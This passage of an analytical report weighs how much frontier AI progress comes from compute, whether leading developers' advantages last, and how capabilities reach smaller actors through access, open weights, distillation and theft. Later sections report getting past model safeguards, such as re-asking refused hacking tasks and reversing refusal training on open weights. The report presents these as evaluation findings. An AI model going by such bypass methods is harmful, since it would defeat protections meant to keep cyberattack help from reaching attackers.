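Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the performance of frontier models to compute. They compare Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30% after an adjustment for guessing, with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 85%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. Extra compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and developer advantages 0.3, but GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's own standards, which subtracted 1.3.

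These figures assume that training compute grew almost 5,000-fold from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, which is probably too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that the largest training runs had "likely" passed 10^26 FLOP, and the estimate for GPT-4.5, 10^27.6 FLOP, is about 40 times that. GPT-4 also came out four months before Llama 2 and used more than ten times its compute, so Llama 2 was not the leading model of 2023.

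The conclusion would still hold if the estimate for GPT-4.5 were ten times too high, because compute would account for 2.1 of the 2.5 points at the same slope. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the outsider's estimates, and compute remained the main source of frontier progress. A more serious gap is that they excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Adding ten of them reduced the estimated contribution of scale to frontier progress, although scale was still the largest factor.

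Efficiency matters far more below the frontier. Google's Flan-UL2 scored just over 15% on the test with 10^23.1 FLOP. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later scored slightly higher with 10^21.4 FLOP, a 50-fold reduction. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold.

Shared progress and developers' own methods contributed about equally to the 50-fold fall, so a newcomer with only the shared methods would need perhaps a seventh of the original compute rather than a fiftieth. Even the 50-fold figure overstates what a newcomer could save, because Nvidia made Minitron by shrinking a larger model and retraining it on that model's outputs.

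Gundlach and colleagues conclude that the largest developers gain most from better algorithms, while Mertens and colleagues conclude that efficiency matters most below the frontier. These findings appear to conflict because the two studies measure different things.

Gundlach and colleagues ask how much compute a new method saves at each scale, and find that it saves the largest runs most. Mertens and colleagues ask how much of a model's score comes from compute and how much from everything else. A frontier developer can get a bigger efficiency gain than anyone else, yet most of its progress can still come from compute if its compute has grown even more. But when a smaller run reaches an old score, it uses less compute than the earlier run did, so the whole improvement must come from efficiency.

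The studies also cover different years. Gundlach and colleagues cover 2012 to 2023, and most of the gain they find comes from the move to Transformers. The data of Mertens and colleagues begin in late 2022, after that move was over and Hoffmann and colleagues had published the Chinchilla rule.

There is also a statistical reason. The regression gives each period a single efficiency factor that applies to runs of every size. If a new method makes compute more productive in large runs, the regression will tend to attribute the improvement to compute. Mertens and colleagues checked whether the slope changed over time and found no significant difference, so their data show no sign of another change like the Transformer, though a smaller one might well go undetected in two and a half years of noisy scores.

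### When the leaders' budgets grow

To see what a growing budget does for the $100 million developer in the worked example, we can take the rate that Gundlach and colleagues use in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They divide the yearly growth in training compute, 5-fold, by the growth in operations per dollar, 1.4-fold, which implies that spending grows 3.57-fold a year. With algorithms improving 2.8-fold, the leader's effective compute after t years is

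(1.4 × 2.8 × 3.57)^t = 14^t

times its starting level. After 1.7 years, efficiency has multiplied it by 10 and spending by another 8.5, for a total of about 85. The table compares this with a constant budget. In the last column, the smaller developer still spends $10 million.

| Years from start | Leader's budget if it grows | Leader's effective compute, constant budget | Leader's effective compute, growing budget | Growing leader's multiple of the $10 million developer |
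| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $100 million | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1.7 | $850 million | 10 | 85 | 85 |
| 3.4 | $7.3 billion | 100 | 7,300 | 730 |
| 5.1 | $62 billion | 1,000 | 620,000 | 6,200 |

The $10 million developer still reaches capability X after 1.7 years, because the leader's extra spending doesn't change what X costs. But by then the leader has 85 times the effective compute that X requires, instead of the 10 times it would have had with a constant budget. The leader is therefore likely to encounter any dangers beyond X sooner.

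If the smaller developer's budget also grows 3.57-fold a year, it reaches X in about 10 months and always has a tenth of the leader's compute. The waits in the original example therefore apply to actors whose budgets stay flat, such as most individuals and academic groups. A well-funded company that decides to catch up could reach X in half the time.

The 3.57 figure agrees with current data. Epoch AI finds that frontier training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, which would give the leader 83 times its starting compute after 1.7 years. An older, lower estimate comes from Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), who found in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. That rate would give the leader 44 times its starting compute, or between 32 and 60 times across the interval.

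Company accounts also show compute spending growing quickly, though they cover running models as well as training them. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) puts the growth at 4-fold a year for Anthropic and 3-fold for OpenAI. At any of these rates, the leader would have at least three times as much effective compute after 1.7 years as it would from efficiency alone.

This can't go on for long. In the last row of the table, one developer spends $62 billion on a single training run, while OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on all its compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that capital spending on AI across the whole industry is already approaching $1 trillion a year. When budgets stop growing this fast, the leader's multiple will stop growing too, but it won't fall back to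 10 unless the leader cuts its spending or others raise theirs.

### How much of the frontier's advance is money

The leader's progress in the table combines a performance effect, from better chips and algorithms, with the effect of a bigger budget. Since the growth rates multiply, we can again find each factor's share by comparing logarithms. Spending accounts for ln 3.57 / ln 14, or 48%, of the growth in effective compute. Algorithms account for 39% and hardware for 13%, so the performance effect accounts for slightly more than half.

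Money's share depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. It falls to 32% using Epoch AI's newer figures for hardware and spending, and Ho's best guess that algorithms and data improve 10-fold a year. It would be 53% at the low end of Ho's range and 23% at the high end. A third to a half is a reasonable central estimate.

Developers can also improve performance by spending more to run a model. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues compared how fast scores rose overall with how fast they rose at a fixed cost per test. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, scores rose about half as fast when the cost was fixed. The difference was much smaller on tests of mathematics and software engineering, possibly because reinforcement learning improved those skills without directly raising the cost of running the model.

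Dividing the credit this way probably understates the role of money. If an algorithm's gain grows with scale, part of the apparent improvement in software exists only because someone paid for a larger training run. Money also helps developers find improvements, because a method that works best at large scale can look unremarkable in a small experiment, and a laboratory that can't afford large experiments may discard it.

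However, Epoch AI recently observed that capabilities improved over a year in which training compute grew little, and it thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Developers may be able to make that kind of progress on a flat budget.

A cap on the number of operations in a training run would stop the leader from using a larger budget or cheaper chips to train a larger model. Its best model could then improve only through better algorithms and data. At the rates in the example, the leader's effective compute would grow 2.8-fold a year instead of the current 14-fold, and an 85-fold advance would take 4.3 years instead of 1.7. If algorithms improve 10-fold a year, the cap would cause a much shorter delay, since the same advance would take 1.9 years with the cap and 1.1 years without it.

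Scale-dependence would make such a cap more effective. Using figures from an earlier version of the paper on algorithmic progress, Forethought estimated that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months with the actual growth in compute, but would have doubled about every 13 months if compute had been held at 10^18 FLOP. Forethought concludes that a cap on training runs depends less on an accompanying ban on algorithm research than some of the cap's supporters believe. This argument is weaker for improvements in data, which Patel and Han found to be substantial even in small runs.

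A reporting threshold has a different weakness, because a count of operations doesn't measure the efficiency gained from secret methods. A developer with a tenfold advantage in efficiency could stay just below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and still train a model that would take its competitors almost 10^26 FLOP.

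## Whether the leaders' advantage lasts

After 5.1 years of rising budgets, the leader in the last worked example had 6,200 times the effective compute of the $10 million developer. How much better its models would be depends on how much models at that level still improve with extra compute, and on what people want the models for.

Some tasks have a performance ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so even a developer with vastly more compute has since had less than one percentage point left to gain. Pilz and colleagues point out that a ceiling weakens the performance effect but not the access effect. The leaders stop improving while the cost of matching them keeps falling, so everyone else catches up.

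Some uses also limit how much a better model can help. A voice-control program that only recognises a fixed list of commands gains nothing from understanding rarer words. Raffel suggests in *When will language models be good enough?* that open-weight models may already be good enough for some tasks, in which case the past year's progress at the frontier "mainly allows for laziness". Even then, the leader may keep its customers. Pilz and colleagues give the example of Google, which built its chatbot into its search engine and office software, making it less convenient to switch to an equally good rival.

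Leading developers have a temporary advantage when a model must reach a certain level of performance to be useful. For example, a language model trained with very little compute can't write coherent sentences, so it is useless as a chatbot. Around the point where the text becomes coherent, a developer with modestly more compute can have a usable chatbot before smaller developers do. That advantage ends once they pass the same point.

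In some contests, only rank matters. A trading program that reacts slightly faster than its rivals can take a profit before they get to it, and being nearly as fast is worth little. The leader can keep winning such contests even when its margin shrinks to almost nothing.

### The meek-models argument

Most uses of language models have no ceiling as obvious as the one in digit recognition. Gundlach and colleagues argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that the leaders' advantage will fade anyway, because returns to compute diminish. They call a model meek if its developer has a small, constant budget.

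They start from a scaling law for the prediction error L of a model trained with C operations of effective compute:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of training can remove the 1.7 of error, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest of the error shrinks as compute grows.

Suppose two developers each start with $1,000, which buys about 10^20 FLOP. Their removable error is 1070 × (10^20)^(−0.155), or 0.85. One developer keeps spending $1,000, so its effective compute grows 3.92-fold a year through better chips and algorithms. The other also raises its spending 3.57-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold. After t years, the gap between their errors is

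gap = 0.85 × (3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)).

Both terms decay exponentially. The small developer cuts its remaining removable error by 19% each year, and the leader cuts its own by 34%. The gap widens at first because the leader's error falls faster, then narrows because the leader has little removable error left.

The gap is widest when both errors are falling at the same speed. The small developer's error falls at a rate of 0.155 × ln 3.92 = 0.212 times its current level, and the leader's at 0.155 × ln 14 = 0.409 times its level. Setting the two speeds equal gives

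0.212 × e^(−0.212t) = 0.409 × e^(−0.409t).

Rearranging, e^(0.197t) = 0.409 / 0.212 = 1.93. Therefore t = ln 1.93 / 0.197, which is about 3.3 years.

| Years from start | Small developer's removable error | Leader's removable error | Gap | Leader's compute as a multiple of the small developer's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 13 |
| 3.3 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 67 |
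| 10 | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 | 340,000 |
| 20 | 0.0123 | 0.0002 | 0.0121 | 110 billion |

The last row only illustrates the mathematics, since the leader would by then be spending over $100 trillion on a training run. But the gap is already closing by the tenth year, even though the leader's compute advantage has grown several thousandfold since the gap was widest.

The 3.3 years are the same for any starting budget, but they begin when that budget was enough to train a leading model. Gundlach and colleagues put this at 2017 for $1,000. GPT-2 cost perhaps $25,000 to $50,000 in 2019, so a developer who kept to that budget would have been furthest behind in about 2022. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, so by the same formula, a developer with a constant $100 million would have been furthest behind in the middle of 2026.

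The gap peaks sooner if the leader starts with more money. A tenfold head start equals 1.8 years of growth in the leader's spending, so in the earlier example the gap between the leader and the $10 million developer peaks after 1.5 years. The gap between the leader and the $100,000 developer shrinks from the start. Large head starts are common. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined.

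The timing of the peak depends heavily on the exponent. If the exponent is 0.057, as in the older scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, instead of 0.155, the peak comes after 0.658 / (0.057 × ln 3.57), or about 9 years. Gundlach and colleagues give about 10.

### What the gap in error means, and the evidence for it

To show what a gap in prediction error means in practice, Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much text an ideal judge would need to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5% chance of being wrong. The judge needs 2.65 divided by the gap, in tokens (words or pieces of words). This comes to 13 tokens when the gap is widest (0.2), 30 after ten years and about 220 after twenty. A real reader would probably need far more.

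They also converted prediction error into scores on MMLU, a test of exam questions. The gap in scores opens and closes in much the same way. If a task requires five correct answers in a row, the leader's advantage lasts longer. The advantage is also smaller at its peak, but that is an artefact of the fitted curve, which levels off at 80% and so gives even the best model only a 33% chance of getting all five right (0.8^5).

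People who only want to run a model catch up faster than those who want to train one. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the size of model someone can run on a fixed budget grows 9-fold a year. A model nine times as large takes about 81 times as much compute to train well, so each year the user can run a model trained with far more compute. This continues until they can afford to run the best model available, provided its developer sells access or releases it.

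The evidence supports the claim about running models better than the one about training them. Among commercial models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, the best scores have moved rapidly towards the best scores at any price. Gundlach and colleagues had no direct figures for training compute, so they compared models by parameter count, which was available only for open models. Parameter count is a poor substitute because a small model may have been trained for unusually long or on a larger model's outputs. The gap between small and large models appeared to be constant or growing, but they call the result inconclusive. For models with 7 billion parameters, which they count as state of the art in 2023, they predicted that the gap would peak around 2027. The largest gap in their test data came in 2023–2024, which doesn't fit their prediction if it reflects a real trend.

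The argument for convergence in training depends mostly on the scaling law. It also requires that prediction error, or something that behaves like it, be the right measure.

### Measures that converge and measures that do not

Fogelson and colleagues, who include all three authors of the earlier paper, asked which other measures of performance would converge. They suppose that one developer's effective compute grows by a factor of a each year and the leader's by a larger factor b, with both starting from C₀. Let P(C) be the performance that compute C gives on some measure, where more compute never makes performance worse. The measure converges if

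P(b^t × C₀) − P(a^t × C₀)

approaches zero as t grows, for every b > a > 1 and every starting point.

On any measure with an upper limit, the gap between a small developer and the leader eventually closes, because the small developer's performance keeps rising towards the same limit, only later. This includes any test scored from 0 to 100%, and current models are already close to the top of some hard ones. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, so no later model can beat it there by more than two points. Epoch AI's capabilities index has no maximum. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

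A measure P(C) without an upper limit converges only if it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, so that P(C) / log log C approaches zero. The proof requires that the rate at which P rises with log log C eventually only increases or only decreases, so it does not cover measures that improve in increasingly rare bursts.

In the example, the logarithms of the two developers' compute grow by ln 14 and ln 3.92 a year. The difference between these logarithms keeps growing, but their ratio settles at ln 14 / ln 3.92 = 1.93. If we take logarithms again, the difference settles at ln 1.93, or 0.66, so the gap on a measure proportional to log log C settles at a fixed size. The gap closes on any measure that grows more slowly than log log C, but never on one that grows faster.

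Very few measures grow as slowly as log log C, which rises only from 4.1 to 4.8 when compute increases from 10^26 to 10^52 FLOP. In practice, then, the question is usually whether a measure has an upper limit. The capability scale of Ho and colleagues has no upper limit and rises with log C, so the gap on it widens by the same amount every year as long as the leader's spending grows at a constant rate.

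These results assume that the ratio of the leader's compute to other developers' keeps growing. Fogelson and colleagues show that compute need not grow exponentially, since the same measures converge if each developer's compute grows as a power of time. But if budgets level off and the ratio becomes constant, the same reasoning moves the dividing line from log log C to log C, so more measures converge. Budgets could well level off, because companies can only keep raising them if better models bring in enough revenue. If customers care mainly about things that converge, the leaders will find it harder to pay for their lead.

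### One ability, two answers

Whether the leaders keep their advantage can depend on how we measure a single ability. In chess, we can assign each player a strength so that a player with strength s₁ beats one with strength s₂ with probability s₁ / (s₁ + s₂). The Elo rating is this strength on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the human world champion has a strength of 1, a cheap program has 100 and an expensive one has 10,000. The cheap program beats the champion 99% of the time and the expensive one 99.99% of the time. If their strengths later rise to 1,000 and 1,000,000, both win more than 99.8% of their games against the champion, and the difference between them hardly matters in those games.

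When the programs play each other, however, the expensive one's share of wins rises from 99% to 99.9%, and the ratio of their strengths rises from 100 to 1,000. Anyone who wants to beat a human can use a phone. Anyone who wants to beat the best program still needs a better one. (This example ignores draws, and in a real game the gap may shrink again as both players approach perfect play.)

The same thing happens with reliability. Fogelson and colleagues show that when a model is nearly perfect on a task, its error rate is roughly proportional to its removable prediction error. Halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much compute. After ten years in the table above, both developers' models would get almost everything right, but the small developer's would make about seven times as many mistakes. A company that automates a million tasks a day would certainly notice the difference, though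 someone who asks a few questions a day might never notice it.

Task length is perhaps the most useful example, because so much commercial interest is in models that work unsupervised. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains how it measures this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It records how long skilled people take on each task, then fits a curve relating that time to a model's chance of success. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

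To see why this length can grow without limit while success on any fixed task cannot, suppose a task has n steps and the model fails each step with probability ε. Its chance of completing the task is (1 − ε)^n, which falls to 50% at about n = 0.69/ε. Cutting the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the success rate per step by less than one percentage point, but it increases the length of task the model can complete half the time from 69 steps to 693.

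Fogelson and colleagues compare a leading developer with one that started level at the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and then kept its budget constant. They assume that the leader's time horizon doubles every seven months, the rate that METR (2026) found for 2019 to 2025. The small developer moves along the same path at 55% of the speed. Their constants give these results:

| Years from start | Leader's 50% time horizon | Small developer's 50% time horizon | Leader's success on a one-hour task | Small developer's success on a one-hour task |
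| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 12% | 12% |
| 4 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 89% | 56% |
| 8 | 1,300 hours | 18 hours | 99.8% | 92% |
| 12 | 150,000 hours | 250 hours | over 99.9% | 99% |

On one-hour tasks, the gap in success rates peaks at 34 percentage points after about three and a half years, then almost disappears. But the gap in time horizon grows from nothing to decades of work. Engineers will eventually be happy with the cheap model for code they check every hour, but they will keep paying for the best model when they want to hand over a whole project.

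Harder tasks converge later. With the same constants, the gap on four-hour tasks peaks at 47 points after nearly five years.

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used, so nobody has tested the long end of the curve. The growth rate may also change. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a simple model in which the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. In that model, if the leaders' compute grew half as fast, so would their time horizon, assuming that AI doesn't speed up its own development.

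There may be no single true measure of capability that would settle whether the leaders' advantage lasts. Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that AI has nothing like the Celsius scale, on which one more degree is always the same amount of extra heat. A higher benchmark score is some evidence that one model is better than another, but not of how much better. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants to know whether a gap is closing must first decide what makes the ability valuable or harmful.

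### How long convergence might take

Even on measures that do converge, the gap usually widens first, because two developers who start level have no gap to begin with. The gap in prediction error takes about nine years to fall back to half its peak with the exponent of 0.155, and about 25 years with 0.057. Someone making policy for the next five years could reasonably ignore convergence that slow.

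Convergence depends on the small developer continuing to benefit from better chips and algorithms, but the leaders have good reason to keep their algorithms to themselves. The leader's investment doesn't have to keep growing for the two to converge, since Gundlach and colleagues found that stopping that growth after five years made little difference to the gap.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

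If secrecy limits smaller developers to half of the algorithmic progress, measured in logarithms, their algorithms improve 1.67-fold a year instead of 2.8-fold. The gap in prediction error then peaks after 4.1 years instead of 3.3, at 0.34 instead of 0.20. The leaders' advantage is larger and lasts longer, but the gap still closes eventually because smaller developers keep making progress.

A lead might also help sustain itself. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main conclusion that capabilities at Anthropic have been advancing about twice as fast (interval 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI itself probably accounts for most of the acceleration. If the company with the best model can use it to find better methods, and keeps both private, its algorithms will improve faster than everyone else's,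 whereas the meek-models calculation assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate for everyone.

### Reinforcement learning

A more basic objection is that developers no longer train models only to predict human text. Gundlach and colleagues argue that models converge because predicting such text requires a limited number of abilities, and the ones left to learn become rarer and narrower as models improve. With reinforcement learning, a model can in principle learn to solve problems that no person has solved. GPT-6 Astra has already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, whose solutions could not have been in its human training text. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their account of convergence applies to reinforcement learning.

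Returns to reinforcement learning do diminish on a fixed set of problems. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study this, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems. They described the share of problems solved, R, with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

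Here R₀ is the share solved at the start, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C_mid is the compute that gives half the total gain, B sets how steeply the curve rises, and A is the ceiling. The ceiling depended on the method. Using more precise arithmetic in one part of the model raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model also had a higher ceiling.

This supports the meek-models argument less than it might seem to. The share of problems solved can't exceed 100%, so by Fogelson and colleagues' theorem it must converge, whatever the effect of reinforcement learning. The curve doesn't show what happens when developers keep moving to harder problems.

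Reinforcement learning may give models new abilities or only make them use existing ones more reliably. If it only does the latter, what a model can learn from human text still sets the limit. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found signs of both. After training on mathematics, their models usually solved more problems at the first attempt but fewer with 1,024 attempts, which suggests that training had narrowed their range of approaches. On a planning task that the original model rarely solved, however, one model's success rose from 3.8% to 9.9% at the first attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts.

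Experiments with chess suggest that the training before reinforcement learning still matters a great deal. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on human games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. A model's prediction error before reinforcement learning predicted how well it would do afterwards, which supports using prediction error as a measure. On hard puzzles, though, reinforcement learning brought out correct moves that the models had almost never chosen before. Models that had trained on more games also improved faster, and the same was true of a language model trained on mathematics. A developer with more compute may therefore start reinforcement learning with a better model and also gain more from each step, at least until returns level off.

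These experiments all used models far smaller than those at the frontier. They don't settle whether reinforcement learning prevents convergence, but they give reasons to expect convergence to take longer than the formula for prediction error implies.

The effect probably varies by subject. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also tested models on work that requires judgment, including designing new evaluations of AI. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hacking is easy to check automatically, while making a pathogen is slow and expensive to check, so the leaders may extend their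 advantage more in hacking than in biology.

### Danger at a fixed level and danger relative to others

Some harms need only a fixed level of model ability. Fogelson and colleagues' examples include reproducing a known software vulnerability, automating a phishing campaign, and guiding a novice through key steps in making a weapon. Once a model can reliably do one of these tasks, a better model adds little to the danger.

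Small actors eventually reach any such level as long as chips and shared algorithms keep improving, even if the underlying ability has no upper limit and the leaders are pulling further ahead. In the table of task lengths, the small developer keeps falling further behind in time horizon but still reaches 92% success on one-hour tasks by the eighth year. If one of those tasks is dangerous, the leader's ability to do tasks a thousand times longer doesn't remove the danger.

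An attacker may not need an especially good model either. Raffel mentions a recent AI worm, a program that spreads itself between computers. It apparently used a rather mediocre model that could run on local hardware, with sophisticated software built around it.

For dangers like these, the lead gives time to respond, similar to the critical period that Heim and Pilz describe. Gundlach and colleagues call this time a "governance window" because regulators can concentrate on a few developers while it lasts, but they add that it also lets a small group accumulate power.

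Other harms depend on how capable the attacker is relative to an opponent. A hacker has to get past defenders who may be using better models, and a propagandist may have to evade software that detects fakes. The leaders' advantage can keep its value in these contests, just as a more expensive chess program keeps beating a cheaper one. There is also no obvious limit to how many targets an attacker can reach or how fast an attack can be.

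Many real dangers fall somewhere in between, because defenders can make a once-fixed task harder. Return to capability X, which cost $100 million at the start and which a developer with $10 million could afford after 1.7 years. Suppose X is the ability to break into a certain kind of computer system, and that defenders use the leaders' models to find and repair flaws. If their work doubles the effective compute that an attack requires each year, the small developer's wait becomes

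t = ln 10 / ln(3.92 / 2),

or 3.4 years. If the requirement triples each year, the wait is 8.6 years. If it grows 3.92-fold or more, the small developer never catches up. The leader's effective compute grows 14-fold a year in this example, so defenders might have enough to work with, but only if they can turn better models into safer systems and the owners of those systems install the repairs.

In biology, defenders may not be able to raise the requirement much. A better model doesn't make the human body harder to infect, and Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein-prediction model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. They consider such imbalances especially important near a performance ceiling, where defenders can no longer count on having a better model. The leaders would still have more chips, so they could run more copies of their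 models or run them faster. That should help them search software for flaws, since many copies can search at once, but it does much less to speed up clinical trials or vaccine manufacturing.

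## How and how soon frontier capabilities reach other actors

In the worked example, the developer with $100,000 waits 2.6 to 5.1 years before it can afford to train a model with capability X. Few people with that budget would wait so long. They could pay to use the model of a company that already has X, download a released model, or train a small model on a better model's outputs. A criminal or a spy might steal the model. None of these routes requires the recipient to repeat the large training run, so the access effect (the falling cost of training a given capability) only sets the longest a small actor might have to wait.

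### Routes that avoid the training run

| Route | Who controls the model afterwards | Can the first developer undo it? | Compute the recipient needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training from scratch | The recipient | No | The full training run, plus hardware to run the model |
| Paid access | The first developer | Yes, for future use | An ordinary computer |
| Released weights | Everyone with a copy | No | Enough to run the model, owned or rented |
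| Distillation | The recipient | No, but it can cut off further outputs | A small training run, plus hardware to run the result |
| Theft | The thief as well as the first developer | No | Enough to run the model |

When a company sells access, the model stays on its servers and customers send requests over the internet. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that this lets the company monitor use, filter out dangerous requests, ban customers, repair safeguards after someone finds a way around them, and withdraw the model. The company can also choose its customers. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks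 by itself, only to trusted defenders of computer systems. But a customer who has used a model to find a flaw in a program still knows about the flaw after being banned.

A company that releases a model's weights (its parameters) permanently gives up these options. Filters and monitoring work only on the company's own servers. Refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, stays with the weights, but AISI notes that anyone who has them can often reverse it easily. Users can sometimes get past refusals without reversing the training. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got it to comply by asking again a few times.

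Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reached a similar view of the previous version, GLM-5.2. It found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks, and pointed out that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust.

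Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which run the models on their own servers and charge for access. If one host bans a customer, the customer can use the same model through another. Some hosts also keep no record of what customers send. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis from around May 2026, mentions that benchmark owners choose such hosts to keep their test questions secret. People who want to hide misuse could also use these hosts.

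Stealing a model's weights gives the thief the same access to them as a public release would. The weights of Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, take up roughly 1.4 terabytes, according to *Kimi K3*, a guide from the chip-rental company Vast.ai. A connection of one gigabit per second could transfer them in just over three hours. Weights shared with a limited group can also leak. Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download.

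### What distillation saves

Distillation does involve training, but very little of it. Suppose a small company wants to improve Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, by training it on one billion tokens of a stronger model's answers. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gives that model's price as $10 per million tokens of output, so the answers would cost $10,000. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

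6 × 32 billion × 1 billion ≈ 2 × 10^20 FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba used 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP to train the original Qwen3-32B, about 37,000 times as much as the small company used. That company spends little because two other developers have already paid for large training runs.

The clearest evidence comes from developers who distilled their own models, as Nvidia did to make Minitron. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also trained six smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. For a small model, imitating R1's reasoning worked much better than reinforcement learning, the method that had produced that reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter version trained on the examples solved 73% of the problems from a mathematics competition at the first attempt, while a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly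 with reinforcement learning solved only 47%.

It is harder to establish how much anyone has gained by distilling closed models. Their developers usually forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs, so a company that does this has reason to keep it quiet. Outsiders can't easily tell a copied skill from one the company developed independently. To limit distillation, developers can hide a model's detailed reasoning and look for accounts that send suspiciously many similar requests, but they can't take back outputs that customers already have.

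### One expensive training run, many users

Kimi K3 shows how several of these routes can combine. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the model's weights in the summer of 2026. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and was close to the frontier on popular benchmarks. Only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did better on one test of office work.

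Moonshot is a secondary developer. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5. That is still far more compute than an individual or a university department could obtain.

Anyone may download Kimi K3, but few people own a machine that can run it. Its 2.8 trillion parameters, at about half a byte each, take up 1.4 terabytes of memory. The model uses only about 104 billion of them for each token, which saves a lot of computation, but the server still has to keep them all in memory. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has about 2.3 terabytes, which leaves some room for the model's working memory. For a service with many users, Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, according to the cloud company Northflank.

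*Kimi K3* says that many teams cannot afford to buy such a server but can rent one and pay only for the time they use. Everyone else can buy access to the model from Moonshot for $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. This gives small actors access years before they could afford to train a comparable model.

On the newer central estimates, if the $10 million developer in the worked example releases its model, the $100,000 developer can have capability X after 10 months instead of 2.6 years, as long as it can pay to run the model. One company's release can therefore give thousands of small actors a capability at once, on a date the company chooses.

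Much of the capability that reaches small actors therefore comes from a few large training runs. In 2026, the most capable open-weight models have come from a small group of developers, including Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Amazon, but none of them controls the supply alone. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes the open-weight market as far more crowded than the closed one, which has about four substantial providers. If one company stopped releasing its models, small actors could use the next best, which might be a few months behind.

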